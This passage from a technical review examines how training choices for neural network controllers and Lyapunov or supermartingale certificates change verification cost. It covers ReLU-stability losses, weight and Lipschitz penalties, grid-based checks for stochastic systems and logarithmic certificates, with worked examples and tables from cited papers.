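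*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* uses the same cells but computes interval bounds for each ReLU in each cell, and adds a binary variable only if the ReLU is unstable there. This saves variables without changing training. The paper does not report how many it saves or how long verification takes without this step. Comparing its running times with those of Wu and colleagues cannot show whether fixing ReLUs speeds up verification, because the training methods differ too much.

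### Training classifiers to have fewer unstable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues went further and changed the training itself. They worked on image classification, where the verifier must prove that no change of at most ε to each pixel can change the predicted label. Their solver had 120 seconds per image. The table shows how each addition to training affected the results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1:

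| Training | Images proved robust | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19% | 2,970 s | 99.17% |
| Plus a penalty on absolute weights | 82% | 22 s | 99.00% |
| Plus removal of small weights | 89% | 12 s | 98.99% |
| Plus removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 92% | 6.4 s | 98.94% |
| Plus the ReLU-stability loss | 94% | 0.49 s | 98.68% |

Adversarial training means training on the worst pixel changes that a gradient search can find. For this first network, the solver was run on only 100 images with an hour for each, so the ratio between the first two times is only a rough guide. Even so, the weight penalty made the largest difference. Xiao and colleagues credit sparsity, because the solver's linear constraints contain fewer variables when many weights are zero. But smaller weights also narrow the interval bounds, which makes more ReLUs stable, and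 the table does not separate these effects.

They set every weight below 0.001 in magnitude to zero. To remove ReLUs, they counted how often each one was on over the training images. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was on for fewer than 10 percent of the images, and with the identity if it was off for fewer than 10 percent.

The ReLU-stability loss adds this term for every ReLU:

−tanh(1 + l·h).

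The product l·h is negative when the ReLU is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign, so lowering the loss pushes the bounds towards the same side of zero. Training computes l and h by interval propagation around each training image. This can misclassify a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse, so the loss applies to every truly unstable ReLU. To reduce these misclassifications in smaller networks, Xiao and colleagues used a tighter version of interval propagation that cancels terms passing through ReLUs that are always on. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, the ordinary version overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by up to 129 percent and the tighter version by less than 37 percent.

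A large weight on this loss cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84 percent and made solving 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. The 4- to 13-fold speed-ups come from smaller weights, which lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The networks were otherwise trained the same way, so these comparisons isolate the effect of the loss well.

The speed-ups cover only the solving time. Building each MNIST problem took another 4 to 10 seconds. If building took equally long with and without the loss, the total time for ε = 0.1 fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.3, instead of 13.

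The loss helped less on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where solving became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. With the larger pixel changes, the share of images proven robust rose from 7 to 20 percent, but test accuracy fell from 51 to 40 percent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these images may need more unstable ReLUs.

### Later work on stable ReLUs

*Neuron behaviour consistency* is a later training method with the same aim. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) combined it with Xiao and colleagues' loss function on a larger MNIST network. The paper reports that this increased the share of properties verified by 87 percent and cut verification time by about 100 seconds. The combination again lowered accuracy.

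Other researchers make better use of stable ReLUs without retraining the network. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) finds them by bound propagation and removes them without changing the network's function, which sped up several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) exploits ReLUs that are unstable on the full input region but stable on the part the verifier is currently examining.

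### Stability over a whole box

The closest evidence for controllers comes from networks that approximate a known function so that a solver can optimise it. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained such networks and measured how long a MILP solver took to minimise their output over the whole input box. That minimisation is more like the search for the worst Lyapunov violation than a check around a single image is.

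The ReLU-stability loss of Xiao and colleagues did little here. On one function of two inputs, it left at least 122 of the 125 ReLUs in the deepest network unstable, and the solver still reached its limit of 1,800 seconds. Tsay replaced the loss with the distance to stability, which for an unstable ReLU is

the smaller of −l and h.

With a moderate weight on this penalty, about half of the ReLUs became stable on the two simpler functions, and most solving times fell below a second. On average, prediction errors fell for the networks with two and three hidden layers and rose by about a third for those with five.

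Tsay attributes the difference to a weaker gradient, which probably comes from the tanh in the loss of Xiao and colleagues. When l = −5 and h = 5, that loss is −tanh(−24), and the slope of tanh there is about 10⁻²⁰. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal from a ReLU with wide bounds, whereas the distance to stability keeps a slope of 1 however wide the bounds are. The bounds around a single image are much narrower, so tanh is steep enough to be useful.

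Tsay also tested a penalty on the gap between the true output and the relaxed problem's output at the training points. This penalty nearly eliminated the gap but left the ReLUs unstable, so the solver still had to branch, and harder problems were still slow to solve. Combining it with a penalty on the width of every ReLU's bounds worked best. For a network with 250 hidden units and five inputs, the combination cut the solving time from more than 1,800 seconds to less than one second, with competitive accuracy.

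Tsay counts a ReLU as unstable if interval bounds allow it to switch within the box, and by this count nearly every ReLU in the networks without a penalty was unstable. Some of these may never have actually switched, so training may have made them stable by tightening their bounds without changing how they behave. Either way, each newly stable ReLU leaves the solver with one fewer binary variable.

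### What would be different for a controller

A classifier can have few unstable ReLUs around each image and still be highly nonlinear, because different ReLUs can be on for different images. But a controller has one region of interest, and if none of its ReLUs switches in that region, the controller is linear there until it reaches the motor's limits. A strong penalty on unstable ReLUs over the whole region would therefore push the controller towards being linear. On the planar quadrotor, a linear controller brought far fewer starting states to the target than a network with ten hidden units did.

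V has the same problem. If all its ReLUs are stable, the network part is linear, and only the added norm can give V its minimum at the target. The norm's absolute values switch at the target, so some ReLUs or absolute values will be unstable in any cell around the target, regardless of training. The clamp must also switch wherever the controller reaches a motor limit.

It makes more sense to apply the penalty to each cell separately, so that ReLUs may switch between cells but rarely within one. Dividing the region into cells already does some of this without a penalty. With a two-dimensional state, a ReLU in the first layer switches along a straight line. If the region is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, that line can pass through at most 39 of the 400 cells. In a layer of eight ReLUs, fewer than one is therefore unstable in a cell on average, whereas all eight may be unstable over the whole region.

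This works less well in higher dimensions. With N pieces along each of d coordinates, the surface where a first-layer ReLU switches can cross at most N^d − (N − 1)^d cells, because it can cross only one cell in each diagonal row. For six coordinates cut into four pieces each, the limit is 3,367 of 4,096 cells, or 82 percent. A ReLU-stability penalty can therefore help more with a quadrotor than with a pendulum, but training would have to compute bounds over thousands of cells, or over a sample of them at each step.

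Network size may also matter. Xiao and colleagues suspect that their classifiers kept their accuracy because they had more units than they needed. Tsay's networks used up to 125 hidden units for a function of two inputs. The jointly trained controllers in the previous section have at most 32, so each ReLU that stops switching may reduce performance more. A fair test would start with a larger controller and let training with the penalty determine which ReLUs remain unstable.

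Removing ReLUs based on how often they switch is also riskier in a controller. A ReLU that is on in only 5 percent of sampled states may be the one that brings the system back from the edge of the region. The proof is still sound if the verifier checks the controller after the removal, but the decrease condition may fail in those states, or the certified region may shrink. Further joint training could then let the remaining weights and V adapt.

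*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a suitable test problem, a planar quadrotor whose dynamics are a shallow ReLU network, so ReLUs are the only nonlinear units in the closed loop. Its controller and Lyapunov function come from the training method of Shi and colleagues, and verifiers must check the Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen rings between two values of V. Retraining this pair with and without a ReLU-stability penalty, then comparing solving times and the sizes of the certified regions, would measure the penalty's effect directly.

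## Do weight penalties and Lipschitz-bounded layers tighten the verifier's bounds?

A penalty on absolute weights cut solving time more than any other change Xiao and colleagues made to the training of their classifiers. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of penalty when they train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. Other researchers use layers whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value. Both methods can tighten a verifier's bounds. But verification also depends on how fast V falls, and a controller with small weights may make V fall more slowly.

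### What smaller weights change

Interval propagation multiplies radii by |W| at each layer, so a layer can widen the widest interval by a factor of at most the largest row sum of |W|. The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of each layer's absolute weights to the training loss. That sum is at least as large as both the layer's largest row sum and its spectral norm, so the penalty tends to lower both.

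The padded controller from earlier can be written as a two-layer network. Its hidden units compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and two more copies of ReLU(x), and its output weights are −1, 1, 40 and −40. The table shows the effect of shrinking these output weights. As before, the task is to prove with interval bounds that V(x) = |x| falls for every x from 0.1 to 1.

| Output weights | Control input | Sum of absolute weights | Product of spectral norms | Boxes |
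|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 40, −40 | −x | 86 | 113 | 117 |
| −1, 1, 10, −10 | −x | 26 | 28 | 48 |
| −1, 1 | −x | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5x | 3 | 1 | 48 |
| −0.2, 0.2 | −0.2x | 2.4 | 0.4 | 117 |

Both measures of weight size fall with each row, but the number of boxes falls and then rises. Through the third row, the penalty removes weights that cancel each other, which tightens the bounds without changing the controller. After that, no cancelling weights remain, so shrinking the weights further weakens the controller. The decrease margin then shrinks while the bounds stay equally loose, so the verifier needs more boxes.

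The violation loss is zero wherever the decrease condition holds, so it does little to preserve the margin. Suppose training requires V to fall by 5 percent per step. The controller u = −x has a gain of 1 and achieves 10 percent, but any gain of at least 0.5 gives zero loss, so the weight penalty keeps lowering the gain to about 0.5. This leaves no margin, so interval bounds fail on every box unless training uses a larger decrease rate κ than the verifier checks.

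The penalty can also fall without tightening any bound. Doubling the output weights in the third row and halving the hidden weights raises the sum of absolute weights from 4 to 5, but leaves the controller and its interval bounds unchanged. Training can lower the penalty by reversing such a change.

### One penalty on every network

Yang and colleagues add c₂‖θ‖₁ to their loss, where c₂ is a positive constant and θ contains everything they train, including the weights and biases of the controller and of any network inside V, the matrix R in V, and the parameters of any observer. They explain that the penalty makes verification easier by indirectly reducing the networks' Lipschitz constants.

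The explanation is plausible, but they report no run without the penalty and no comparison of different values of c₂. The instructions for their code, *Lyapunov Stable NN Controllers*, don't describe such a test either. It is therefore unknown how much the penalty affected their verification times.

Xiao and colleagues do isolate the effect of an L1 penalty, but for image classifiers verified with a MILP solver. Adversarial training had already made the classifiers' weights sparser, but they still needed the penalty to make most of the proofs feasible. They attribute the speed-up to sparsity, but α,β-CROWN, which Yang and colleagues use, processes large batches on a GPU and probably saves little time from scattered zero weights. For that verifier, most of any gain would have to come from tighter bounds.

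The penalty also affects V and the controller differently. If training multiplies V by 0.1, the penalty falls but verification gets no easier. The threshold ρ shrinks with V, so the certified region stays the same. The margin and the looseness of the bounds both shrink tenfold, so the number of boxes stays the same too. Smaller weights in V therefore help only if they make V smoother relative to its own size.

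The controller's output can't be rescaled in this way because it is a physical quantity such as a torque. A penalty on the controller can remove weights that cancel each other out, but it also lowers the gain. In the observer, smaller weights can weaken the corrections to the state estimate. Yang and colleagues use one constant, c₂, for all the networks, so even a run with c₂ = 0 would not show which networks benefit from the penalty. Showing that would require a separate constant for each network.

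### Layers with a built-in limit

When training penalizes the Lipschitz constant, its final value depends on how the penalty balances against the rest of the loss, and a good balance can be hard to find. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives an example from text classification, where the aim is to prove that changing a few characters cannot change the predicted label. Single-layer models trained with the penalty either gave almost the same answer to every text or had almost no answers that could be certified. They could not easily match a model whose constant was limited to 1 by construction.

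One such construction is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. ReLU and tanh have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by √γ changes this bound to γ.

This construction also excludes some functions that satisfy the limit. The controller u = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the version in the table uses two layers, each with a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers' weights by √2 turns it into u = −0.5x. With two ReLUs and no biases, this is the strongest symmetric controller that spectral normalisation allows at γ = 1. A designer may therefore have to set γ well above the desired gain.

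Limiting spectral norms does not stop interval bounds from growing either. Suppose one layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees and the next rotates it back, with biases that keep every ReLU on. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, and the network's output differs from its input only by a constant. But the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to 1.41, so the interval bounds for a square input box double in width over the two layers. After ten such layers, they are 32 times as wide. In a layer with 128 inputs and a spectral norm of 1, the absolute values in a row can sum to 11.3. An L1 penalty penalizes these sums directly. Linear bound propagation avoids the problem in this example because it combines the terms from both layers before bounding them.

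### A verifier that uses the limit

A known Lipschitz limit is most useful if the verifier can put the number straight into its bounds. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami do this in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They work in continuous time, limit both V and the controller by construction, and derive limits on V's second and third derivatives from the same layers. Let L be the number of layers in V, including the output layer. With spectral normalisation and tanh units, V's curvature is at most

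0.77 · γ^1.5 · (L − 1),

where 0.77 is the largest second derivative of tanh. The limit on third derivatives grows with γ².

For a box with centre c and half-widths v, V is then at least

V(c) − |∇V(c)|·v − ½H‖v‖²,

where H is the curvature limit. Take γ = 1, one hidden layer and a box whose half-diagonal ‖v‖ is 0.1. The Lipschitz limit alone allows V to differ from its value at the centre by 0.1. The curvature limit allows it to differ from its tangent plane by less than 0.004.

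The verifier uses the best available bound for each box and runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The system has a bounded disturbance, such as wind or friction, so V must decrease for every value the disturbance can take. The proof shows that trajectories reach a small neighbourhood of the target and stay there, which is weaker than converging to the target.

Training starts from LQR and uses sampled states. The loss requires V to fall by a fixed extra margin, which is possible because the loss excludes a ball around the target. The limit on V makes this margin more meaningful, because training could otherwise meet any fixed margin by scaling up V, which would loosen the verifier's bounds by the same factor.

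The table shows how long the decrease check took, averaged over four seeds, when V had one hidden layer of 128 tanh units.

| System | State dimension | Controller's Lipschitz limit | New verifier | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 38 | 0.7 s | about 989 s; two of four runs timed out |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 3 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 12.5 | 1.3 s | about 107 s; three of four runs timed out |
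| Cart-pole | 4 | 84 | 13 s | over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 24 | 8.4 minutes | over 6 hours |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 3 | 9.5 hours | over 12 hours |

α,β-CROWN completed this check only on the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds. It returned invalid numbers on the next four systems and an internal error on the arm, so the table says little about which verifier would be faster if both worked.

The derivative limits help on the harder systems. On the cart-pole, the full method finished the check in 13 seconds, while using only the Lipschitz limit on the same kind of network did not finish in four hours. On the pendulum, the simpler bounds were faster, at 0.17 seconds against 0.71. Wei and colleagues don't measure how much time the Lipschitz-bounded layers save. They trained ordinary networks with Chang and colleagues' method on the three smallest systems, but report no verification times for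 those networks. In their comparison of untrained networks, the curvature limit grows much faster with depth for ordinary layers than for Lipschitz-bounded ones.

The choice of layer affects both verification time and the size of the certified region. Wei and colleagues mainly use sandwich layers, which limit pairs of weight matrices together and are more flexible than spectral normalisation. With three hidden layers in V, the cart-pole check took 78 seconds with sandwich layers and 41 seconds with spectral normalisation, and the average certified regions were almost the same size. On the pendulum, spectral normalisation saved no time, and its certified region covered 60 percent of the box, compared with 74 percent for sandwich layers.

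Some of the proofs may also be weaker than they look. The verifier reports success if its upper and lower bounds on the worst margin are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the quadrotor, V has to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ times the distance to the target, or about 10⁻⁷ at the edge of the excluded ball. That is smaller than the verifier's tolerance, so a run that stopped on this rule would not prove that V falls there. Wei and colleagues do not report whether any run stopped this way.

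### Varying the limit on V

Wei and colleagues repeated the verification with different Lipschitz limits on V, again with four seeds each, and every run succeeded. The limit barely changed how long the decrease check took on the three smallest systems. Lowering it from 4 to 1 cut the cart-pole's time from 18 to 11 seconds. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 cut the quadrotor's time from 506 to 293 seconds and the arm's from 9.5 to 5.1 hours.

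Wei and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such gains. A lower limit can simply scale V down, which shrinks the margin along with the error in the bounds. The tolerance stays fixed at 10⁻⁶, so it becomes easier to meet and the check is less precise relative to V. A very flat V is also harder to train because its gradients are tiny. Still, part of the speed-up may be real. Halving γ halves V's greatest possible slope but divides its curvature limit by 2.8, so the bounds can tighten relative to the margin. The sweep's reported results don't include the sizes of the certified regions, which could also have changed.

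In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli also vary a Lipschitz limit on V and leave the controller unrestricted. They use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz form of V. The limit they vary is ν, the most its inner network G can stretch a distance, and they keep the lower limit at 0.5. V's slope at a state is at most ν² times the distance to the target. The table gives the combined time for joint training and verification, the number of rounds and the certified area.

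| ν | Pendulum: time | Rounds | Area | Path tracking: time | Rounds | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 s | 3 | 262 | 44.5 s | 1 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 74 s | 1 | 147 | 46.3 s | 1 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 101 s | 1 | 97 | 46.5 s | 1 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 152 s | 1 | 84 | 50.1 s | 1 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 162 s | 1 | 64 | 867 s | 2 | 10.4 |

On path tracking, the time barely changed until ν reached 16, when it rose to 867 seconds. The average time per round was almost nine times as long as at ν = 8, so the extra round alone does not explain the rise. On the pendulum, the tightest limit was the slowest overall because it needed three rounds. Its average time per round was the shortest, at 55 seconds, and this average rose steadily as the limit was loosened, reaching 162 seconds at ν = 16. But two of the three verification attempts at the tightest limit failed, and a failed attempt may take less time than a full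 proof.

Each row comes from a single seed. In the same paper's main experiment, path-tracking times across five other seeds at ν = 2 had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, far more than the differences between the first four rows. On the pendulum the standard deviation was 10 seconds, so the rise from 74 to 152 seconds is less likely to be chance. The tightest limit gave the largest area on both systems, so smaller regions don't explain the faster runs. Ledesma Martin and Pauli caution that too tight a limit may keep V from taking a suitable shape, so that training or verification fails.

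### How much gain the controller needs

Lowering the controller's Lipschitz limit would tighten part of Wei and colleagues' bounds, but neither sweep varies that limit. Their controller contains ReLUs and a clamp, so it has no curvature limit. The verifier therefore bounds the change in control input within a box only by the Lipschitz limit times the box's half-diagonal. The error from this bound shrinks only in proportion to the box's width. The bound also misses any cancellation between the input and the state, just as intervals do for x + 0.1u. On the pendulum the Lipschitz limit is 38, so in a box with a half-diagonal of 0.01 the bound allows the torque to change by up to 0.38 newton metres.

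But if the limit is too low, no controller can stabilise the system. Wei and colleagues' pendulum has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, so without friction its angular acceleration is 9.81 sin θ + u, where θ is the angle from upright and u is the torque. Suppose the controller's Lipschitz constant is 9 and its torque is zero at the target. If the pendulum is at rest at a small angle θ, gravity pulls it away from upright with a torque of about 9.81θ and the controller can oppose this with at most 9θ, so the pendulum moves further away. The same happens wherever it comes to rest near upright, so it can never stop and turn back there. No Lyapunov function exists for such a controller, however tight the verifier's bounds are.

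Wei and colleagues avoid this by setting the controller's limit at or slightly above the gain of LQR, which is known to stabilise the system near the target. High gains also make a controller more sensitive to measurement noise, and they suggest filtering the measurements to reduce this. But LQR is not designed to find the smallest gain that works, and on the pendulum the gap between 9.81 and 38 is wide. Limits in this gap could give tighter bounds, a smaller margin or both. To see which effect is larger, one could train controllers at several of these limits, with V's limit fixed, and count the boxes.

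## How does the controller's Lipschitz constant set the cost of checking on a grid?

When a verifier checks V on a grid of states, the controller's Lipschitz constant appears directly in the formula for how fine the grid must be. This makes the verifier easier to analyse than one that uses bound propagation, for which the effect of a penalty on the controller's weights is hard to predict. Since 2021, one line of work has used the grid check to certify neural controllers for systems with random noise, usually by training the controller and V together.

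### From grid points to every state

Suppose every state x in the region lies within a distance τ, called the mesh, of some grid point g. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the controller, the dynamics and V, where the dynamics f take the state and the input together. Moving from g to x then has these effects:

1. The control input changes by at most L_π·τ.
2. The state and input together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
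3. The next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, so V at the next state rises by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
4. V at the current state drops by at most L_V·τ.

Adding the last two amounts shows that the fall in V over one step is at most Kτ smaller at x than at g, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

So if V falls by more than Kτ at every grid point, it falls at every state. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule in this form.

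The formula depends on the norm used to measure distance. Lechner and colleagues use the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute differences in all coordinates. The distance is then the sum of the differences in state and input, which gives the factor L_π + 1. With Euclidean distance, √(1 + L_π²) would be enough, so the same K is still valid but slightly larger than necessary. The mesh and all three constants must be measured in the same norm.

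### What a steep controller costs

If L_V = 2, L_f = 1, and V falls by at least 0.06 at every grid point, the mesh τ must be just under 0.06/K. The table shows roughly how many grid points this takes when every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Each grid point covers a box that extends τ/d in each direction, where d is the dimension, so that the corners are τ away in the 1-norm.

| L_π | K | Mesh | Points in two dimensions | Points in four dimensions |
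|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 | 0.0027 | 540,000 | 4.6 trillion |
| 1 | 6 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 26 billion |
| 0 | 4 | 0.015 | 18,000 | 5 billion |

Cutting L_π from 9 to 1 allows a mesh 3.7 times as wide, so the grid needs about 13 times fewer points in two dimensions and 180 times fewer in four. Lowering L_π further has less effect, because K is still 4 even when the controller's output is constant. In every row, checking the grid in four dimensions still takes a lot of computation.

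The table keeps the margin at 0.06 while the controller changes, which is realistic only if the added steepness doesn't help V fall, as with a sharp kink that does nothing for stability. In the one-coordinate running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1u with V(x) = |x|, let u = −kx. Then L_V and L_f are both 1 and L_π is k, so K = k + 2. For x from 0.1 to 1, the smallest fall in V is 0.01k. The mesh must therefore be below 0.01k/(k + 2), which is 0.0009 for k = 0.2, 0.0033 for k = 1 and 0.0082 for k = 9. The steepest of these controllers allows the coarsest grid, so a penalty on L_π would increase the number of grid points.

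K also fails to account for cancellation, just as interval bounds do. For u = −x, the fall in V is 0.1x, which changes by only 0.1 per unit of x, yet K is 3. Part of the excess comes from using one constant for both arguments of f. The input affects the next state only a tenth as much as the state does, so separate constants would lower K to 2.1. The rest arises because V(x) and V(x⁺) rise and fall together, while K is computed as if they moved in opposite directions.

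### Certificates for systems with noise

Lechner and colleagues apply the rule to systems whose next state also depends on a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Because some disturbances may raise V, they require only that V fall on average.

The mathematics comes from supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never greater than its current value. A gambler's money in an unfair casino is an example. A *ranking supermartingale* is a function V that is never negative and satisfies

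the expected value of V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0 at every state outside a target set. Since V loses at least ε per step on average and can't go below zero, the system reaches the target set with probability 1, in an expected number of steps of at most V(x₀)/ε from the starting state x₀. If V(x₀) = 3 and ε = 0.06, the limit is 50 steps. Leaving out the target set also avoids the problem that the margin vanishes at the equilibrium.

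The same grid rule applies when the disturbance is random, because the bound Kτ holds for every value of the disturbance and so also for the average. To bound that average at each grid point, the verifier divides the range of the disturbance into cells, bounds V(x⁺) over each cell with interval propagation, and combines the bounds according to the cells' probabilities. A successful check therefore proves the result for every state, and the probability in that result describes the system's noise, not doubt about the check.

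### How K enters training

Lechner and colleagues put the grid condition straight into the violation loss. At each training state, the loss is

max(0, average of V over sampled next states − V(x) + τK).

Unlike the losses of Chang and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, this loss includes the margin that the verifier will need. K depends on the weights, so training can lower the loss either by making V fall faster or by making the networks less steep. Lechner and colleagues train with τ = 0.1, which is 10 to 50 times the mesh their verifier uses. The larger value allows for numerical error and for the looseness of the bound on the average.

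A constant V also has zero loss, since its Lipschitz constant is zero, which makes K zero. The verifier rejects it because the grid condition requires V to fall by strictly more than Kτ.

A second term limits the Lipschitz constant directly. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, apply it to both the controller and V. For each network the term is

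λ · max(0, product over layers of the largest column sum of |W| − threshold),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The largest column sum of |W| is the most that a layer can magnify a distance in the 1-norm, so the product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The L1 penalty of Yang and colleagues keeps pushing weights towards zero for as long as training lasts. This one stops at the threshold, so it is less likely to weaken a controller that is already smooth enough. Lechner and colleagues print their own version of the term with the threshold and the constant swapped, which would penalise V for being too smooth, but their explanation and one of their theorems show that they meant the opposite.

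Žikelić and colleagues say that smaller constants speed up verification significantly by allowing a wider mesh. The formula for K supports this, provided the margin does not shrink too much. But their two experiments do not measure the penalty's effect, because they vary the type of certificate and whether the controller is trainable, not the penalty.

### Which papers train the controller

In their experiments, Lechner and colleagues first train the controller by reinforcement learning with a Lipschitz penalty, then fix it and train V. They describe joint training only as a possible extension. Both of their systems have two state variables, and the controllers have two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, far more than the controllers verified with α,β-CROWN. Finding and verifying V took 559 seconds for a linear system with a limited input (mesh 0.002) and 176 seconds for a pendulum (mesh 0.01).

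When V fell at every grid point but not by enough at some of them, the verifier could refine the grid by splitting only the cells around those points. With this step, the pendulum took 176 seconds and two rounds of training instead of 2,020 seconds and five rounds, but the linear system took 3,007 seconds instead of 559. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the step's value depends on the system.

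Žikelić and colleagues train the controller and V together to make the system reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with at least a given probability. Their second experiment starts from controllers that have had only a little reinforcement learning. With the controller fixed, the method failed on all three systems. With joint training, it certified a probability of 96.7 percent on the linear system and 80.9 percent on a collision-avoidance task, but still failed on the pendulum. This is good evidence that joint training can repair a controller, but it doesn't show that joint training reduces the computation needed to verify one. The original controllers may not have met the requirement at all, in which case no V could have certified them.

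Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, also train both networks. Lechner and colleagues had assumed that the system can't leave the target set once it is inside, which is often false when there is noise. Ansaripour and colleagues drop this assumption by requiring V to fall on average wherever it is at least M, including in part of the target set, and to be at least

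M + L_V·Δ + δ

everywhere outside the set, where Δ is the longest possible step and δ is positive. One step out of the inner region, where V is below M, can raise V to at most M + L_V·Δ. From there, the probability of leaving the target set before returning to the inner region is below a fixed number less than 1. The system may leave the set several times, but with probability 1 it eventually stays.

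A large Lipschitz constant L_V for V requires a finer grid and raises the value that V must reach outside the target set. Ansaripour and colleagues observe that training takes fewer rounds with a Lipschitz penalty on both networks and a term that keeps V's minimum inside the target set. This observation covers the two terms together, so it does not show how much the penalty contributes by itself.

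The same group described the general scheme in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023). The scheme is a version of the counterexample-guided loop in which the grid check is the verifier and the grid points that fail it are the counterexamples.

### Why high probabilities need fine grids

A reach-avoid certificate V must satisfy conditions on its size as well as its decrease. Žikelić and colleagues require V to be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, where p is the probability they want to guarantee. The probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 or below ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. Setting λ = 1/(1 − p) therefore bounds the probability of entering the unsafe set by 1 − p.

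For p = 99 percent, V must rise from 1 to 100 between the starting states and the unsafe ones. For p = 99.9999 percent, it must rise to a million. If the two sets are 0.5 apart, L_V is at least 198 in the first case and about 2 million in the second. Every term in K contains L_V, so even a perfectly smooth controller would need an extremely fine grid. V can't be scaled down because the conditions fix its values.

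Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent the logarithm of such a certificate. The network's output then has to rise only from 0 to 4.6 for p = 99 percent, or to 13.8 for p = 99.9999 percent. If the sets are 0.5 apart, the smallest possible L_V falls from 198 to about 9 for p = 99 percent, and from 2 million to about 28 for p = 99.9999 percent.

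Taking the logarithm of the certificate helps because it bounds the error between grid points as a percentage of the certificate's value instead of a fixed amount. An ordinary certificate is steepest near the unsafe set, but the grid rule applies that largest slope everywhere, including where the certificate is small and nearly flat. If the logarithm has Lipschitz constant K, moving a distance τ can multiply the ordinary certificate by at most e^(Kτ), so the allowance for error between grid points is small wherever the certificate is small.

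In an example from Badings and colleagues, p is 99.99 percent and the network outputs 5 at a state, so the ordinary certificate there is e⁵, or 148.4. With K = 20 and a mesh of 0.001, the logarithmic check requires the expected next value of the ordinary certificate to be below 145.5, a fall of 2 percent. The older check would multiply K by 10,000 and require a value below −51.6, which is impossible for a function that is never negative. Requiring the same 2 percent fall with the older check would take a mesh more than 60 times finer, and so over 3,600 times as many grid points in two dimensions.

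The change also makes the decrease harder to achieve when there is noise, because the new condition takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which is always at least as large as the plain average. Badings and colleagues find that this matters less in practice than the smaller range of values.

They also remove the final "+ 1" from the formula for K. That term accounts for how much lower V can be elsewhere in the cell than at the grid point, which interval propagation usually bounds more tightly. In the earlier table, K would fall from 22 to 20 for the steep controller and from 6 to 4 for the smoother one, with any gap left by the interval bound added to the lower values.

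### Tighter constants for the same controller

The verifier uses an upper bound on each Lipschitz constant, since computing the true constant of a neural network is intractable. If the bound is loose, the verifier needs as fine a grid as it would for a steeper controller. The padded controller from earlier, whose four hidden units have output weights −1, 1, 40 and −40, shows how loose the usual bound can be. The largest column sums of its two layers are 4 and 40, so the bound is their product, 160, while the true constant is 1.

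Badings and colleagues tighten this bound in two ways. First, they weight each hidden unit by its influence on the output. The product of column sums uses an output weight of 40 for all four units, but two of them have a weight of only 1. Using the correct weight for those two lowers the bound from 160 to 82.

The second improvement uses the identity ReLU(y) = y/2 + |y|/2. The first term is linear, so we can multiply the weights on either side of it before taking absolute values, which lets +40 and −40 cancel. This gives a constant of 2 for the linear part, while the absolute-value part still gives 82, and their average is 42. In the running example, the two improvements lower K from 162 to 84 and then to 44, but the true constant would give 3. On a small network in the paper, they lower the bound from 10 to 6 and then to 4, which is the true constant.

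Computing the improved bound takes 0.2 seconds, or far less once the code has been compiled. LipBaB, a solver for Lipschitz constants, usually takes more than 100 seconds to find a better bound. Speed matters because the loop recomputes the bounds in each of its 3 to 10 rounds, and a round of verification takes only about 20 seconds.

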